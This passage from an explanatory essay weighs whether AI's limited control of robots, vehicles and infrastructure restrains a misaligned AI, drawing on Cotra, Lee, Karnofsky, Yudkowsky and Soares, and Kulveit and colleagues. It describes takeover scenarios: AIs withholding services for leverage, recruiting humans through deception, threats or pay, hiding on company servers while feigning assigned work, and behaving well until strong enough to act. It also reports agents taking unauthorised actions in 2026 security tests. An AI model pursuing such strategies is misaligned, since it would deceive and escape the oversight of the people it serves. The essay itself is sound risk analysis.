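AI systems have kept improving at such intrusions. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-protected simulated business network in every completed attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limits: the developers' safeguards were off, no person or AI was responding to the intrusion, and the network was smaller and tidier than most real ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove a model could evade a capable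 security team.

The known unauthorised agent actions from 2026, at Hugging Face and in AISI's challenge, affected computers, accounts and software. No published report links either incident to damaged machinery or an injury. The agents in both were working on computer-security tests, so the absence of reported physical harm may be due to their tasks as much as to any difficulty in causing such harm.

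## How does control of machines compare with digital access as a source of power?

Control of machines and digital access give an AI different kinds of power. A robotaxi fleet has great physical force but can only drive, while a software agent has no physical force of its own but can attempt most things a person could arrange from a computer. The table compares five kinds of system, mainly using figures from Waymo's fleet in November 2026, Tesla's home batteries during the September 2026 heatwave in California, and the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues studied.

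| | Robotaxis | Warehouse fleets | Cooling plants | Virtual power plants | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of one decision | Up to 4,488 cars | Hundreds of robots on one floor, more if sites share a planner | One plant, up to a dozen settings | About 110,000 batteries | Any account, network or person the agent can contact |
| Physical force | Two-tonne cars in traffic | Robots carrying loaded shelves, mostly behind fences | Changes in temperature and water flow | 517 MW on a record evening | None of its own |
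| Range of tasks | Driving | Moving goods within a site | Cooling | Charging, discharging and switching | Most remote work, with uneven reliability |
| Speed of spread | Years for new cars, two weeks for new software | Years for new robots, one update for a new planner | Weeks or months per site | Months to enrol homes, minutes to send an instruction | Minutes, given spare computers |
| Reversibility | Easy for a wrong turn, impossible for a death | Usually easy, though goods may break | Hours, unless food spoils or computers fail | Hours to recharge, longer after a blackout | Easy for a file with a backup, hard for a delivery |
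| Time to stop | 1 day for the company, 6 for the regulator | Seconds, but deliveries stop too | Minutes, with a return to the old program | Minutes, which is too slow for a sudden swing | Quick on the developer's computers, uncertain elsewhere |

The stopping times for robotaxis come from the freeway restrictions of 2026. Several other entries are judgements based on how the systems work, because companies rarely publish stopping times.

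The five systems differ most in how many kinds of tasks they can do and how quickly more of them can be deployed. A robotaxi can't repair a pump, and each additional car has to come from a factory. An agent can change tasks in seconds, and a company with spare computers can start thousands of copies. But much of what an agent can do in the physical world depends on other people's choices. It can write to a courier, who may ignore the message, whereas a robotaxi's software moves the car directly.

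A robotaxi carries its driving software on board, so it may keep moving without a data connection, but police can find it and block the road. An AI agent is harder to find, but many agents depend on the servers of a few companies, and governments can restrict those companies. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration, fearing cyberattacks, banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos model and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June 2026.

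An order like this can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the most capable ones.

### Damage, bargaining and survival

How much the number of machines matters depends on what an AI would use its power for. It could try to do damage, gain bargaining strength, or survive without human help.

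An attacker can do damage with very few machines. The intruder who destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer needed access to only one refrigeration system, which did not have to be run by AI. The kind of machine and its location matter more than the number of machines, since one car beside a road crew is more dangerous than 1,000 robot vacuum cleaners. Slow adoption of AI gives little protection against such attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan expect companies to adopt AI gradually, but they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to do so.

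Bargaining strength comes from controlling something that others can't easily do without:

loss from a refusal = value of the service per day × days until a replacement is running

Suppose a warehouse ships $1 million of goods a day, and the AI that routes its robots stops doing so. If the old planning program can take over within an hour, the warehouse fails to ship about $42,000 of goods. If engineers need six weeks to build a substitute, it fails to ship $42 million of goods, even though the number of robots is the same.

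An AI that wanted to bargain would need to control a service that people couldn't quickly replace, and to keep control for longer than an attack would require. Robotaxis offer little leverage as long as human drivers can carry the passengers. A data centre's cooling might offer more, because the computers could overheat before staff restored manual control. Threats can also work without AI-run machines, as when criminals lock a company's computers and demand a ransom.

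AIs would need far more to survive without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. Robotaxis and thermostats would do almost nothing to help. The AIs would need machines to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, build power stations and repair everything that broke. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, human or robotic.

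### The restraint argument

AI's dependence on people is the basis of an argument that a shortage of AI-run machines restrains a misaligned AI:

1. To hold power for long, an AI needs working power plants, chip factories and repair crews.
2. AI-run machines do a tiny share of that work.
3. People do the rest, and they can refuse.

If all three premises are true, an AI that turned against people would eventually lose the electricity and chips it runs on, so an AI that understood this would have good reason not to try. The argument applies to survival and, to some extent, to bargaining. It does much less to rule out damage, because a blackout caused by an AI would leave people without power even if it also shut down the AI.

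### How long could an AI last without industry?

Electricity would run short before chips did. Data centres often keep only a day or two of fuel for their backup generators, so they would soon depend on the grid, which people have to repair. If 9% of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after seven years. An AI with a secure power supply would therefore have years to find a substitute for today's chip factories.

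An AI that disabled human society would probably also stop the production of its own replacement parts, because chip factories depend on trade between many countries.

The first premise is weaker if an AI leaves people alive and working. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while depending on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour. She thinks AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, because otherwise they would destroy themselves too. A reckless or mistaken AI might still kill everyone before it could sustain itself.

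An AI might also survive using technology unlike today's industry. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss AIs that direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find something that works, but he thinks it could take decades. Bacteria show that microscopic things can copy themselves using common materials, but they don't show that an AI could design ones that make computers. Counting today's robots can't establish whether an AI could survive this way.

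### Who does the work now?

The second premise has the best support. The AI-run machines with the clearest records carry passengers, lift parcels, cool buildings and charge batteries. There is little sign of AI-run machines mining quartz or repairing power lines. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population, which would be about 1% of the world's workforce. Lee did not dispute this guess. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs.

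The remaining human work is also spread around the world. Lee's examples include climbing telephone poles, connecting fibre-optic cables in crawl spaces and looking after equipment at a particular mine in Chile. If a robot can do 99% of a job at that mine, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs, hire people for the rest and then expand production.

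The number of people who sustain AI could stay high even as their share of the work shrinks. Suppose 30 million people sustain AI today and machines take over 99% of their work. The same output would still require 300,000 people, and ten times the output would require 3 million.

Lee's other concern is tacit knowledge, practical skill that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on such skills, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. She also expects future AIs to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing factory workers would increase output much, because he thinks the routine tasks are probably already automated.

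Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Robot production gives a rough test of the shorter forecast. If humanoid shipments doubled every year from Omdia's estimate of 13,000 in 2025, companies would have shipped about 27 million by the end of 2035, similar to the number of human workers Cotra thinks AI needs now. But if each robot wore out after a year, only about 13 million would be working. The robots would also have to become far more capable than today's, because a humanoid that can carry boxes can't replace a technician in a chip factory.

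Lee doubts that such growth would be smooth. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots from the company Starship on a university campus and thought they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still uncommon in most places. He suspects that maintenance and thin profits held them back more than a lack of technology. Cotra expects fewer obstacles inside the AI industry, which is lightly regulated and eager to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation there by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough.

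### Could people refuse?

People can refuse to serve a misaligned AI only if they know they are serving one. A power station feeds a whole grid, and its workers can't tell which customers' computers are running a misaligned model. Cutting off a suspect data centre might also interrupt the banks and hospitals that use it.

Refusal also becomes less effective as an AI needs fewer people. If one worker in 10,000 would knowingly help a misaligned AI, it would have about 360,000 helpers worldwide. That is far too few if it needed 30 million, but more than enough if it needed 10,000 and could find people with the right skills. Cotra says that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

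Those helpers might not need much skill either. Lee agrees that an AI could one day run a society by using cameras and earpieces to direct people, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do all the work. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. The workers could still stop working, but they might understand little of what they were building.

Readers of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, have argued over how well human involvement protects against AI. One wrote that people are not a safe "air gap", the security term for keeping a computer disconnected from any network, because large numbers of people come to believe falsehoods and act on them. Another replied that true believers drive most such movements and the social experience holds them together, so software might struggle to start one from nothing. But an AI that needed only a few technicians could pay them instead of starting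 a movement.

The third premise is therefore true of humanity as a whole but less certain for any particular group of workers. Protection is greatest when an AI needs many people in many places and those people can see what their work is for.

### Limits outside the AI

AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a broader case that physical and institutional limits will continue to constrain AI. They describe a long series of steps between a new AI capability and its effect on society: developers have to turn a model into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They argue that an AI couldn't overcome many of the limits on its power just by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside it.

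This argument is mainly about the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's separate safety argument is that people can control AI even if it has the wrong aims, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard. They say a reader could accept either argument and reject the other. The slow spread of AI-run machines supports the economic argument but helps little in judging the safety argument.

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience against deliberate misuse, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. AI might help someone plan an attack with a biological weapon, but the attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments could make each of these harder to get by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They also want AI-assisted security tests for power grids, hospitals and schools, which they say have weak defences. They admit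 that the US government has done little of this, so some of the limits they rely on don't exist yet.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their view of its risks. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, and that governments may have to keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such bans depend on a single point of control, which one technical breakthrough could defeat. Even on their view, a ban could give defenders a few months to prepare, but the time would be wasted if nobody strengthened the defences.

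oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, criticises the reasoning itself. Effects may arrive gradually at first, she argues, but it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. The same applies to machine counts, as the possible conversion of Tesla's customers' cars shows.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives much more weight to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that faster improvement would still leave the outside limits in place. That is convincing when the limit is the three years it takes to open a mine, but less so when the limit depends on people saying no. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Claude's success in the fundraising experiment is weak evidence against this prediction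 because the sums were small.

### Power without bodies

Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who has written widely on AI risk, argued in 2022 that an AI would not need a body to defeat humanity. His essay, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines an AI that can do whatever a person could do remotely from a computer, and assumes that one exists by about 2036. Training such a system would take far more computation than running it, so the developer could use the same computers to run many copies:

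number of copies = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

Based on estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, this comes to several hundred million copies running for a year, equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies. Karnofsky compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who could affect Earth only through the internet.

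Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to unplug servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks they could still find a safe base. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises, and have them rent property and servers. They could also stay on a company's own computers while appearing to do their assigned work. From such a base they could develop weapons, set up factories and operate machines remotely.

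These plans still require physical work, since someone has to deliver the servers and build the factories. Karnofsky shows how an AI might begin without machines of its own, but not how it could manage without human or robotic labour. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether enough people would help, knowingly or not. He also assumes that the AIs would share a goal and cooperate, leaving the reasons to other essays. The Hugging Face attack showed that hundreds of agents can quickly start working together, but all of them ran on one company's computers.

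Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would find ways to win that its opponents couldn't foresee, much as a beginner can't foresee how a chess program will win. It could start with the internet and the people it could reach there, then develop technology that made human industry unnecessary. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* discuss possible examples of that technology.

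In their view, the AI would not have to hate anyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the number of machines AI runs today hardly matters, because a superintelligence could work around any shortage. But they could say the same whether there were 10,000 robots or 10 billion, so no count could test their claim. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Lawfare's review says the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Better evidence might come from how quickly AI systems turn scientific ideas into working physical technology, and how much human help they need.

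### When people become less necessary

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without any attack or plot by AI. They argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But they think these institutions' less visible need for people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders may matter more. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour. A government that mistreats its workers may lose revenue, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd.

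As AI takes over this work, people's refusal to do it disrupts the institution less. The formula for bargaining strength also applies to people. If taxi drivers strike and a driverless fleet can replace them within an hour, they lose most of their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxes and so can pay less attention to their citizens.

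They expect competition to drive the change. A company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country may fear falling behind its neighbours. One institution may not be able to correct another. For example, if machines replaced most workers and the government supported those workers with taxes on AI companies, people would have an income but would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

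A count of AI-run machines would miss much of this shift, because AI can take over hiring, investment and legal drafting without controlling any physical equipment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Machines matter more for police forces and armies, because replacing a soldier with an autonomous weapon also removes someone who might refuse an order. Another post by Ajeya Cotra describes a later stage in which every country relies on a fully automated military. At that point, she writes, AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

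In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) replies that Kulveit and colleagues describe processes that reinforce one another but few that resist them. In practice, people interpret a new technology, organise for or against it and change its course. They may react before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of powerful AI.

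Some governments have already pushed back. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Lithuania restricted remote access to solar inverters. But resistance can be brief, as with the American ban on access to Mythos, which ended soon after it began. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but conflict could make people lose influence faster. They probably have a better chance of keeping it while employers and governments still need them.

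### Reassurance or delay?

AI runs so few machines today that an AI is very unlikely to be able to survive without people. Whether that remains reassuring depends partly on how people decide to hand over more machines. They will usually do so because the AI has behaved well with the ones it already runs.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence that an AI is aligned if a misaligned AI would have a reason to wait before acting against people. In Karnofsky's scenario, misaligned AIs mostly do their jobs while their numbers and responsibilities grow, as revolutionaries may put off an uprising that is too early to succeed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is misaligned, and that a misaligned AI would always behave well while it needed people. Ten years of good behaviour during that period would leave the chance at 10%. If half of misaligned AIs would instead have revealed themselves in that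 time, the chance would fall to about 5%.

The incidents of 2026 are mildly encouraging because agents that break into other companies' systems during a test are not waiting for a better opportunity, and their mistakes warn people while the agents still depend on human industry. But those incidents can't show whether a more capable AI would be as careless.

A delay is also valuable if people use it to improve their defences and study how AI systems behave, but less so if their ability to run things without AI declines in the meantime. A plant with one AI-run cooling system and no staff who can operate it by hand depends more on AI than a plant with ten such systems and a conventional program ready to take over, even though the second plant has more AI-run systems to count.

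Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure whether AI has become self-sufficient, because people will still do scattered tasks and it won't be clear how replaceable they are. Companies could reduce some of this uncertainty with regular tests, like the daily switches in the cooling trials. For example, a warehouse or a utility could run without its AI one day a month and record which jobs its staff could no longer do.
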